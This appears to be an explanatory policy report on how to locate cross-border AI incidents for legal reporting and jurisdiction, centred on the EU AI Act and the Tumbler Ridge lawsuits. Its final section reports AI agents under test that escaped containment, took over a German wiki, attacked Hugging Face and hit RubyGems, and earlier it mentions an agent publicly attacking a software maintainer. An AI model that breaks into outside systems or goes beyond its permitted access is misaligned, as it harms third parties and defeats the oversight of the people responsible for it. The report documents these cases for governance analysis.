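# Where an AI incident happens when the harm crosses borders

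## What "where" means for a model served worldwide

A widely used definition of an artificial intelligence (AI) incident comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly wealthy countries. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives it as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which at least one AI system causes harm, directly or indirectly, because of the way people built or used it or because it malfunctioned. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, property, communities or the environment. It may also be a breach of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights.

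Some governments now require companies to report the most serious incidents, and victims have begun to sue over them. Both reports and lawsuits need a location, because a report goes to a particular country's authority and a court usually requires some connection between the case and its territory. But companies train a model in one country, run it in data centres in several others and serve it to users almost everywhere.

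A shooting in Canada shows that the parts of a single incident can be in different countries. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a town in northern British Columbia, killed two family members at home and six people at a school before committing suicide. OpenAI, the Californian company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, had earlier banned the shooter's account because it found the shooter's use of the chatbot alarming, but the shooter had opened another. Andrew Weichel (2026) reported for CTV News, in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, that victims and families had sued in California, alleging that OpenAI was negligent because it did not report the chats to the police.

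The developer, OpenAI, is based in the United States, while the user, the victims and the school were in Canada. The data centre that ran the chats may have been in either country or a third. OpenAI offered ChatGPT directly to the public, so there was no separate deployer (an organisation that uses someone else's AI system in its own work). If the shooter had reached the model through another firm's app, that firm's country would also have been involved.

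### Four questions in one

The shooting happened in Tumbler Ridge, but the AI side of the event is harder to place. Asking where it happened raises four questions: who must be told, who may investigate, which court may hear a claim, and whose law applies.

The families say the police should have been told before the attack. Probably no law written for AI required this. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that as of May 2026 only the EU and California required reports of AI incidents, with New York to follow in 2027. The EU rule covers any "serious incident", such as a death that an AI system led to. The two American laws cover a narrower class, the "critical safety incident", at a few leading developers. Canada had no such rule, and California's is meant for catastrophes and losses of control. Some would not count the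 shooting as an AI incident. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) ran ten cases, including this one, through a test of which incidents need an international response. The test classified the shooting as "discard" on the grounds that the AI might have helped detect the danger but was not part of its cause.

Who may investigate depends on who can obtain the evidence. British Columbia's police can search a house in Tumbler Ridge and question neighbours, but they have far less power to obtain files held by a Californian company. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the provincial government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

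In dozens of motions in September 2026, OpenAI asked the American court to dismiss the families' suits and leave them to the courts of British Columbia. It argued that the case depends on the province's police, mental-health care, gun rules and schools, that the witnesses and records are there, and that California has only a "generalized interest in regulating companies headquartered in the state". These are the kinds of reasons that US judges weigh under *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets them decline a case that a foreign court is better placed to hear. The argument about records is weaker than it looks, since OpenAI holds the chat history. Three days after news of the motions, British Columbia itself sued in California over the company's failure to report the violent activity, according to Jamaica Observer's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting*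 (2026).

Courts regularly decide cross-border disputes under foreign law, so a judge in California could keep the cases and still judge OpenAI's conduct by the law of British Columbia. One event may therefore involve a warning owed to Canadian police, an inquiry that depends on American-held files, a trial in California and a Canadian standard of care.

### The facts that tie an event to a country

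Private international law determines which country's courts hear a cross-border private dispute and which country's law applies. It relies on connecting factors, which are facts that tie an event to a country, such as where someone acted or where someone else was hurt. Regulators' powers depend on similar facts, though which facts count varies by statute. Six connecting factors matter for AI.

| Connecting factor | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
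|---|---|---|
| Place of the act | People can know and follow the law of the country in which they act. | Developer, deployer and user may each act in a different country, and a fault in training may have no identifiable moment or place. |
| Place of damage | Victims can rely on the standards around them, and companies bear the cost of harm they cause abroad. | One model can do damage in a hundred countries, and harm to a mind or a reputation is hard to put on a map. |
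| Seat of the company | It is easy to find, and the staff and documents are often there. | The company picks it, and its home government may care little about victims elsewhere. |
| Victim's residence | Victims can complain at home, in their own language. | The company may have had no reason to expect a victim there, and claims about one fault scatter across many courts. |
| Market served | A company that offers a service in a country can expect to follow its rules. | A chatbot open to nearly everyone gives nearly every country a claim to act. |
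| Server location | It is a physical fact, and the logs may be there too. | Companies shift traffic between data centres for reasons of cost and load, so the location can be pure chance, and users never learn it. |

Legislators tend to combine these factors. The EU's Rome II Regulation of 2007, which decides which country's law governs most non-contractual claims, starts from the place of damage. If both sides live in the same country, that country's law applies instead. For defective products, the court considers the country of the victim's habitual residence, then the country where the victim acquired the product, then the country where the damage occurred. It applies the law of the first one where the product was on sale and the producer could have foreseen this. If the producer could not have foreseen sales in any of the three, the law of the producer's home country applies.

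A chatbot that its provider openly offers in the victim's country would normally fall under the first rule in the sequence, if a court accepted that it was a product. The regulation doesn't cover defamation or breaches of privacy, though, and chatbots can cause both. Each EU country still applies its own rule to those.

### Diffuse harm and borderless harm

All six factors assume that someone has noticed the event and that it has at least one identifiable location. An AI harm may go unnoticed or have no identifiable location.

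Diffuse harm affects many people, each slightly or rarely, so it becomes visible only when someone adds up the cases. Suppose a chatbot fault seriously injures one user in a million each year. A country with three million users has three cases, which its hospitals and police will probably treat as unrelated. Among a billion users worldwide, there are a thousand cases. Each case has a clear location, but no national authority sees enough of them to suspect a common cause.

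Reporting thresholds make this worse when they apply to one incident at a time. Gomez and colleagues point out that California's law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or gravely injures over 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage, and that the law has no provision for adding incidents together. They contrast this with EU rules that require banks and other financial firms to group computer failures that share a root cause. Under those rules, damage in two or more member states is itself one measure of how serious a failure is.

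Their hardest case is psychological harm from chatbots. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The figure does not mean that ChatGPT made them ill, and nobody can tell whether the harm in any one conversation would have occurred without it. A test for cross-border harm is therefore met every week. Constant alerts are useless, but turning them off would hide the harm. Gomez and colleagues want regulators to respond to abnormal changes in the rate, as banks do with fraud losses. That requires agreed categories of harm and a continuous flow of data, which only developers could supply for now. Ten cases sorted by a few researchers' judgement cannot show how often reporting rules miss such harm, though the text of California's law plainly contains no provision for adding harms together.

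Borderless harm has causes or effects in several countries at once, so an incident can have too many possible locations or none. In one of the ten cases, a group linked to China used Claude Code, a programming tool made by the American company Anthropic, to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. Each of those countries could say that the incident happened on its soil, and so, with some justification, could the United States. In another case, an AI agent (a program that pursues a task on its own) researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Nobody has identified the agent's operator or the model behind it. The victim's home could still serve as a location, but the place of the act, the company's headquarters and the server's location are all unknown, so a rule that assigns reports to any of those places can't be applied.

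A harm can be borderless without being diffuse, or the reverse. The Tumbler Ridge case is borderless, but the eight deaths were concentrated in a small town. A national benefits system that wrongly refuses one family in ten thousand does diffuse harm inside a single country. Pooling the records would reveal the refused families. It would do little for Tumbler Ridge, where everybody knew of the harm at once and the dispute is over who gets to deal with it.

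### Choosing the forum, and reporting nothing

When several countries qualify as the place where an incident happened, someone chooses among them. Forum shopping means choosing the court or regulator whose rules most favour the chooser. The European Commission proposed the Rome II rules in 2003 partly to reduce this, arguing that if each country's courts apply a different law to the same accident, parties will sue wherever the law suits them best.

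"Forum shopping" is usually a criticism of claimants, but companies do it too, and they can do it in advance through their terms of service. In 2026, xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, relied on such a clause to try to move a user's privacy suit from California to Texas. According to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*, the federal judge refused because Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give users reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms. A company could redesign its screens to address that problem.

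The other possibility is that no authority hears of the harm. Under-reporting is the gap between the harm that occurs and the harm that reaches an authority or a public record. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that public databases of AI incidents draw mainly on news stories and voluntary submissions, while developers hold far better data and have poor incentives to share it. Mengesha and colleagues add that news-based collections favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English. A country whose press writes in another language may therefore look safer than it is.

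They also tried to measure the gap for one kind of harm, conversations in which a chatbot encourages a US user's suicidal thoughts or fails to discourage them. They found 12 matching entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit. Because some entries summarise many cases, the 12 represented between 10,000 and 110,000 harms. They estimated that about 4 million such conversations took place that year. The estimate is based on OpenAI's published figures, extended to every other company's chatbots, so it may be far off. Even if it were ten times too high, there would still have been several hundred thousand conversations, compared with 12 entries.

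### One fault, how many incidents?

Those 12 entries raise a problem that researchers have not settled. The OECD definition covers a "series of events", so one incident may contain many harms, but it gives no rule for where a series ends. Editors of the AI Incident Database have struggled with this for years. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor can enter the scandal as one incident covering all the families or as a separate incident for each family, and the paper describes a tension between the two.

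An earlier paper, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022), proposed recording a repeat of a known incident, with the same system, the same causes and similar harm, as a numbered "variant" of the original. Each number would carry a prefix for the body that issued it, which might one day be a country code. More recently, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, treated one harmful event or one continuous episode as one incident, and counted later lawsuits, fines and recalls as part of it. It kept doubtful cases separate because wrongly merging two incidents erases one of them, which is worse than leaving a duplicate. That rule is sensible for a database, but it does not help much with a fault that harms one person in Peru in March and another in Finland in June. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and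 colleagues, 2026) still lists the question as open.

The problem with a territorial rule depends on what counts as one incident. In the earlier example, a chatbot fault injures a thousand people around the world. If that is one incident, it passes a threshold of 50 victims, but it happened in dozens of countries and none is the obvious place to report it. If it is a thousand incidents, each belongs to one country, but none is large enough to report there. The OECD's common reporting form allows either count, because a reporter can select every country where the incident occurred. The form has no field that separates the developer's country from the victim's, and the country field is not one of its seven mandatory fields.

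## The EU rule that sends a report to the country where the incident occurred

Under the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states, the country where an incident occurred determines who receives the report, whereas the OECD's form lets a reporter leave the country blank. Article 73 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, in the "Member States where that incident occurred".

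The EU AI Act does not define "occurred". The word is easy to apply when a surgical robot injures a patient in Lyon, but harder to apply when software runs in one country and sorts people in several others.

### Who reports, and how fast

The provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The rule covers only high-risk systems. Some of these are products that the EU already regulates, or safety components of such products. Others serve sensitive purposes listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives exam scoring, credit scoring and "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as examples.

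A general-purpose chatbot is not normally high-risk in this sense. If the Tumbler Ridge shooting had happened in an EU town, OpenAI would probably not have had to report it under Article 73. Article 55 separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them.

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

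- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The final deadline is normally 15 days after the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If someone has died, the deadline is 10 days, and the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal relationship. The deadline is two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a "widespread infringement", the Act's term for certain breaches that affect several countries. To meet the deadline, a provider may send an incomplete report first.

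Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published for consultation on 26 September 2025, a fault is causally linked to a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred in the form it did without the fault. The link can be indirect. In one of the draft's examples, a recruitment system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer then considers only the people who passed. Harm that results from users' own unexpected errors does not count.

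The draft is less clear about when the 15-day deadline starts to run. In one paragraph it starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident, and in another when the "provider/deployer" does. Suppose an employer notices discrimination on 1 March and tells the software company on 10 March. The deadline is 25 March if only the provider's awareness counts, and 16 March if the deployer's counts too. To keep such gaps short, the draft gives deployers 24 hours to tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties.

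After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must notify the Commission immediately whether or not it acts. If the incident breaches fundamental-rights law, the authority also informs the national bodies that protect those rights.

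Under Article 73, providers report only breaches of fundamental rights if other EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on them, as the draft says it does for many banks and energy companies. The same applies to medical devices, whose own reporting rules use similar wording about where an incident occurred.

### Systems that run outside the Union

Article 2 applies the Act to providers that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, and to deployers based in the EU. The Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is intended for use in the EU and is used there. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the Act as applying globally to companies that place AI on the EU market.

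The output rule is meant to prevent companies from avoiding the Act by running the software abroad and importing only the results. But the reporting duty is narrower. Suppose a firm in Munich pays an agency in Mumbai to rank its job applicants, and the agency uses a tool sold only in India. The firm uses the ranking in Germany, so the tool may well fall under the Act. Article 73, however, covers high-risk systems "placed on the Union market", and nobody placed this tool there. Read literally, the article doesn't require the tool's provider to report a discriminatory ranking.

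A company that builds a recruitment tool only for its own use raises the same problem. The Act calls this "putting into service" and distinguishes it from placing on the market. Another paragraph of Article 73 names both, which makes it harder to argue that one implies the other. The Commission's draft leaves out the words about the Union market when it describes the reporting duty. The Commission may read the duty more broadly, or its officials may just have shortened the text.

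### A duty with no systems to apply to yet

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept that general start date and did not change the wording of Article 73. But it postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

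The postponed rules include Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk. Until Article 6 applies, no system is legally high-risk, so a duty on providers of high-risk systems binds nobody. This consequence follows from the dates, though it does not appear in the Omnibus. The list of sensitive uses already exists and plainly includes CV-sorting software, but it has legal effect only through Article 6. The postponed rules also include the deployer's duty to pass on news of an incident.

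Even after December 2027, many systems may be exempt from the reporting rule. The Act will apply to a system already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not they change. A private recruitment tool that went on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years. Software companies revise their products often, so the exemption may not last long in practice, though that depends on which revisions count as significant.

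The Omnibus also created an exception for companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model, or on one from the same corporate group. They will report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of the national authorities. The AI Office must then promptly pass the relevant information to the authority of the member state where the provider or its legal representative is situated, even if the people harmed are in another country.

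The exception covers recruitment, but not AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, or certain systems from police, border authorities and financial institutions. Reports also go to the AI Office when the AI system is part of one of the largest online platforms or search engines.

### Two readings of "occurred"

Article 3(49) supports two answers to the question of where an incident occurs. Its wording defines the incident as the fault that leads to harm, which suggests that the incident occurs where the system went wrong. For software, this could be a data centre or the office where somebody acted on the output. But a fault becomes a serious incident only because of the harm it causes, and the draft guidance describes the reporting duty as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns and correct them in time. That purpose favours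 the place where the damage occurred, or at least where someone used the system, since the country hosting the data centre may have no victims to protect.

The draft adds only that if the provider does not know the exact location, "it is the business location of the deployer that counts".

This is practical because a provider usually knows who its customers are, but it has some odd effects. A provider that collects little information about where its customers use the software can rely on the fallback more often than one that keeps careful records. A multinational employer has business locations in many countries, and the draft has no rule for choosing among them. If the deployer is a Swiss agency that recruits for Austrian firms, its business location is outside the EU, where no authority exists to receive the report.

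The sentence is also still a proposal, as far as the public record shows. The Act required guidance by 2 August 2025, and Latham & Watkins (2025), another law firm, expected a final version to apply from August 2026. According to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission had not published a final version by late July. Uuk (2026) reported no final guidance among November's developments in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, but one issue of a fortnightly newsletter is weak evidence.

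### One rejected applicant and five countries

Which country receives the report can depend on how the rule is read, as an invented case shows. In 2028, an American company sells CV-sorting software that it built on another firm's language model. The software runs in a data centre in Ireland. A manufacturer based in Germany uses it to fill an engineering job at its plant in Poland. A woman living in Austria applies, and the software rejects her because of her sex.

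| Country | What happened there | Support for reporting there | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The company designed and trained the software. | None. | It is not a member state and has no authority under the Act. |
| Ireland | The software produced the rejection. | The definition of a serious incident starts from the malfunction, which took place here. | The provider could have run the software elsewhere, and no one in Ireland was involved. |
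| Germany | The employer acted on the result. | The draft's fallback is the deployer's business location. | The fallback applies only if the provider does not know the exact location. |
| Austria | The applicant lives here and learned of the rejection here. | She suffered the harm here, on one view. | The Act uses residence to define widespread infringements but not in Article 73. |
| Poland | She lost the chance of a job here. | The breach concerns access to work in Poland. | She may never have been there, and the plant may have had no part in the decision. |

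If the incident occurs where the software is located, the provider sends one report, to Ireland. If it occurs where the employer uses the software, the provider sends one report, to Germany. If it occurs where the harm happens, the report could go to Austria, Poland or both. Article 73 refers to "Member States" in the plural, so a cautious provider could report to all four.

Germany has the best claim, assuming the German head office made the decision. The employer's reliance on the software there turned a score into a rejection, and the draft's fallback also favors Germany. If the Polish plant ran its own recruitment, the employer used the software in Poland, and Poland's claim is stronger.

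There may also be no report at all. Under the draft, only breaches that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale" should be reportable, and one rejection is not large scale. But the draft lists a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender as an example of a reportable breach, so the Commission seems to have in mind the system's repeated practice. Someone would have to discover that practice before it could be reported, but the applicant gets a standard letter, the employer sees a list of the candidates who passed, and the provider may see neither the job nor the person.

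The result would be different if the American company had built the software on its own language model. Suppose its legal representative is in the Netherlands. The company would report to the AI Office, which would inform the Dutch authority, but the Act does not require the AI Office to inform Germany, Austria or Poland. Because a foreign provider chooses where to appoint its representative, it has some choice over which national authority learns of its incidents. This choice matters less than it might because the AI Office has exclusive power to enforce the Act against such a provider. The Polish authority could ask the AI Office to look into a suspected breach, and the AI Office would have to answer within four months, but the Polish authority would first need grounds for suspicion.

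### Widespread infringement

The Act does have a concept for harm spread over several countries, the "widespread infringement". Article 3(61) defines it as an act or omission that breaches EU law protecting individuals' interests and meets one of two tests.

Under the two-other-states test, the breach must harm, or be likely to harm, the collective interests of people living in at least two member states. The two cannot include the state where the act originated or took place, the state of the provider or its representative or, if the deployer committed the breach, the deployer's state. A breach by the German manufacturer that affected groups of applicants in Austria and Slovakia would meet the test, but one that affected only applicants in Germany and Austria would not.

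Under the three-at-once test, the same operator must be committing the breach in at least three member states at the same time, and the breaches must have common features, such as the same unlawful practice.

The Act does not put an "or" between the two tests, but they are almost certainly alternatives. The definition closely follows one in a 2017 EU consumer protection regulation, which does have the "or".

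Both tests depend on location. The two-other-states test assumes that the act's place of origin can be identified, which is difficult if the fault arose gradually in training. If the fault arose in the United States, the exclusion has no effect because no member state is the place of origin. The three-at-once test does not need an origin, but it requires counting the states where the breach is "occurring", which again raises the difficulty of locating it.

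The legal consequences of a widespread infringement are also modest. It shortens the reporting deadline from 15 days to two, but the report still goes to the authorities of the states where the incident occurred, and Article 73 does not appoint one of them to lead the case. On the draft's reading, a widespread infringement must be reported only if it is also a serious incident. The definition includes breaches that are only likely to cause harm, but that likelihood alone would not require a report.

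### A small bias in twenty countries

Now suppose the software's bias is slight and 2,000 employers in twenty member states use it. In each country, 5,000 women and 5,000 men apply through it every year. They are equally qualified, but the software passes 20% of the men and 19% of the women.

Because of the bias, about 50 women per country miss out on an interview each year, or 1,000 women in all. An employer with 50 female applicants a year would wrongly reject one extra woman every two years, too few for the employer to notice.

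A national authority would also have trouble detecting the bias, even with complete data for its own country. If the software treated men and women alike, chance would still produce a gap of at least one percentage point in its figures about one year in five. The combined data from all twenty countries cover 100,000 women and 100,000 men, and chance would produce a gap that large in them less than once in ten million years.

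Only the provider is well placed to combine the data, but it may not have the data because employers hold the applications. The Act lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias, under strict safeguards. The Omnibus extended that permission to deployers but did not require them to look for bias.

If the provider did find the bias, the number of reports would again depend on how the rule is read. The provider would send one report, to Ireland, if the incident occurred at the data centre, but twenty reports about the same fault if it occurred where the employers are or where the applicants live. It might also send none, because the draft does not specify whether "large scale" refers to the whole Union or to each country. A thousand women across the Union might be enough, but 50 in each country might not.

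Whether the two-day deadline for widespread infringements applies here depends on who committed the breach. If the provider did, for example by neglecting its duty under the Act to check its training data for bias, then one operator is committing the same breach in twenty states and passes the three-at-once test. But EU rules on equal treatment at work mainly bind employers. If the employers committed the breach, there are 2,000 operators, and most of them recruit in a single country. Those employers would fail both tests, so the deadline might not cover their breaches even though the harm is spread across many countries.

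### What local reporting can and cannot do

There are good reasons to send reports to the country concerned. In the recruitment case, German inspectors can read the employer's files, visit its offices, judge its hiring practices against rules they know, and involve the national anti-discrimination body. The AI Office would find much of this difficult from Brussels, and the Omnibus lets it ask national authorities to carry out inspections on its behalf. A person who suspects a breach can also complain to an authority under Article 85, even if the provider has noticed nothing.

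National authorities must forward every serious incident to the Commission, so reports made locally can still be pooled. If twenty countries each received a report about the same software, the Commission would receive all twenty, which weakens the objection that nobody sees the whole picture. However, the Commission can only add up incidents that somebody has already recognised as serious, so fifty lost interviews in each of twenty countries would probably never reach it.

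The system also relies on national authorities that are ready to act. FPF found in late July 2026 that only a limited number of governments had notified the Commission of their single points of contact under the Act. It named Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania, and three more whose notifications awaited a final national decision. Germany, Austria and Poland were not among the eight. Recruitment incidents cannot trigger a report until December 2027, so these three countries may still notify the Commission in time.

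It is less clear how one country would learn of a report made in another. Article 73 refers to the EU's existing procedures for exchanging warnings about dangerous products, which work well for a toy that the authorities can describe and recall. In the Commission's draft, the section on the Commission's own role in AI incidents contains only an unfinished note about informing other authorities and an "Alert System". Article 73 does not provide for reports to countries outside the EU, so if the rejected applicant had lived in Serbia, no authority there would have been entitled to one.

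## Europe's questions about the escaped agents of 2026

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, the separate reporting rule for the most powerful general-purpose models, does not mention where an incident happens. The Act calls these models "with systemic risk" and presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The report goes to the same office whether a model built in San Francisco causes harm in Lisbon or Tallinn.

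That would have spared the provider in the recruitment example from choosing among up to four national authorities. The rule had its first serious trial in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents under test had got into other organisations' computers. It was clear where a report should go, but lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered those agents, and much of the disagreement was about territory.

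### What goes to the AI Office

Location still plays some part in Article 55. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes it as requiring the provider to report to the AI Office "and, as appropriate, to national competent authorities". The Act does not specify which country's authorities, or when it is appropriate to tell them.

The practical detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply. Euronews (2026) reported that most leading Western AI companies had signed it, with the notable exception of Meta. The deadline for a first report depends on the kind of harm, and it runs from the moment the company learns that its model was involved:

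- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The Act itself defines a serious incident by four results, and hacking is not one of them. Based on that wording alone, a company could argue that it did not have to report a break-in that destroyed nothing. That argument is weaker for a company that has signed the Code.

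The Code also covers near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that the term appears nowhere in the Act. Under the Code, companies must consider near misses when they identify risks, and a near miss can oblige them to reassess their safety framework or update their report on a model. They do not have to report each one to the AI Office, so an escape that does no damage may go unreported. To make companies less reluctant to report, the Code states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

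### Three escapes, and one that went unreported

In May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents took over DseWiki, a 25-year-old German programming site, and used it as a message board. *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026) reported that they wrote more than 18,000 posts, according to the research group Nightingale Collective. OpenAI acknowledged the episode on 5 September, after knowing about it for weeks. Two days later the Commission confirmed receiving a formal incident report but did not disclose when, which matters because the law requires reports "without undue delay".

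OpenAI may not have been legally required to file that report. Nobody stole anything, and according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. Hennis could not fit the event into any of the four results listed in the law. He suggests that OpenAI might have reported it anyway because the company had just told the public that its disclosure practices needed to expand, and a narrow reading of the law would then have looked bad.

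On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* contradicted this account, stating that OpenAI had not reported the wiki. The confirmation by Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, is better evidence, and Euractiv may have relied on its own coverage from before the report became known.

The Hugging Face attack in July was more serious. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, has its headquarters in New York and an office in Paris. According to Benton, the attack involved 1,200 agents over five days. OpenAI disclosed it publicly and, Euractiv reported, notified the AI Office. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, still complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web. Both accounts can be true, because Article 55 does not require the AI Office to pass reports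 on to members of parliament.

On 31 July, Anthropic announced that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, according to Fortune (2026). In September, Google made a similar disclosure about its Gemini model and three companies.

A third OpenAI case shows the limits of a rule that relies on the provider to report incidents. In May, OpenAI's agents used RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reported that the registry accepted no new accounts for four days in mid-May and had to delete over 500 malicious files. OpenAI says its agents were doing harmless tasks and gathering public information, and that it could not confirm researchers' claims that the agents had looked for security flaws to exploit. The Commission told Euractiv that it knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI,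 but had received no formal report. Euractiv concluded that OpenAI might be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

Outside researchers, not the AI Office, brought the wiki and RubyGems incidents to light. Having a single place to report incidents helps little if the provider does not notice an event or decides that it falls below the reporting threshold.

Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog called the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events. If he is right, only an authority in Brussels could have demanded a report when an American company's agents attacked an American platform.

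### What the Commission asked

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*, these powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are, and refusing an information request is punishable. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

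The Commission's first formal requests went to more than 30 providers and covered security, independent testing and monitoring of models in use. It then turned to the two companies behind the summer's incidents. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, cited a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had judged them insufficient. The German newspaper Rhein-Zeitung had reported the requests on 9 October in *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

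By late November the Commission had asked for more information. According to Uuk's summary of the reporting, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The question about where the EU was affected is unexpected, because the rule sends reports to the AI Office whatever the answer. The Commission probably needs the answer for other reasons. It may want to know which national authorities to inform, and harm inside the EU would make its case harder to challenge. It has to rely on the companies for the facts, because they hold the logs that show which computers the agents reached.

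On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said, more cautiously, that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced any investigation.

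Timing could also be a problem for the Commission, because all four incidents took place before its power to fine began on 2 August 2026. The duty to report had already applied for a year by then. A company could argue that the Commission can't punish it for what happened in May, and the Commission could reply that a failure to report continues until the company reports.

### Does the Act cover a model under test?

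The argument against coverage by the AI Act starts from Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development of a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, who calls the Act "product legislation" built around concepts such as placing on the market. On that view, an escaped test model is a laboratory accident, and other laws, such as those against hacking, should deal with it.

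The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial that somebody deliberately runs outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data about a system. An agent's accidental escape into another company's systems does not fit that definition well, even though it happens in the real world.

The Commission takes the opposite view. It told Soares that providers' duties to assess and reduce risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. Parts of the Act support this. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, which can happen before training ends. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model.

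Recital 97 supports both sides. One sentence provides that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, and the next excludes models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping. Recitals are not binding and cannot override an article, so the Commission's case is stronger if it rests on the articles.

Its lifecycle reading also has a gap. Treating a model's training and testing as part of its regulated life makes sense if the company eventually sells the model in the EU, but when an agent escapes, the company may not have decided whether to release the model. Suppose an agent breaks out on 1 July and the company launches the underlying model in Europe on 1 October. The report would have been due in early July, under a duty that depended on a decision in October. If the company never releases the model, there may be no duty, even though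 the escape was just as dangerous.

That gap matters for the Hugging Face attack because an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in it, according to OpenAI's technical report. Andrš (2026), who quotes the report in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that keeping a model in-house does not necessarily keep it outside the Act. Recital 97 offers some support, because it exempts internal use only if the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A company whose internal models write the code for the products it sells would have trouble meeting the first condition. But the attack happened during a test, and testing a model is different from using it for work.

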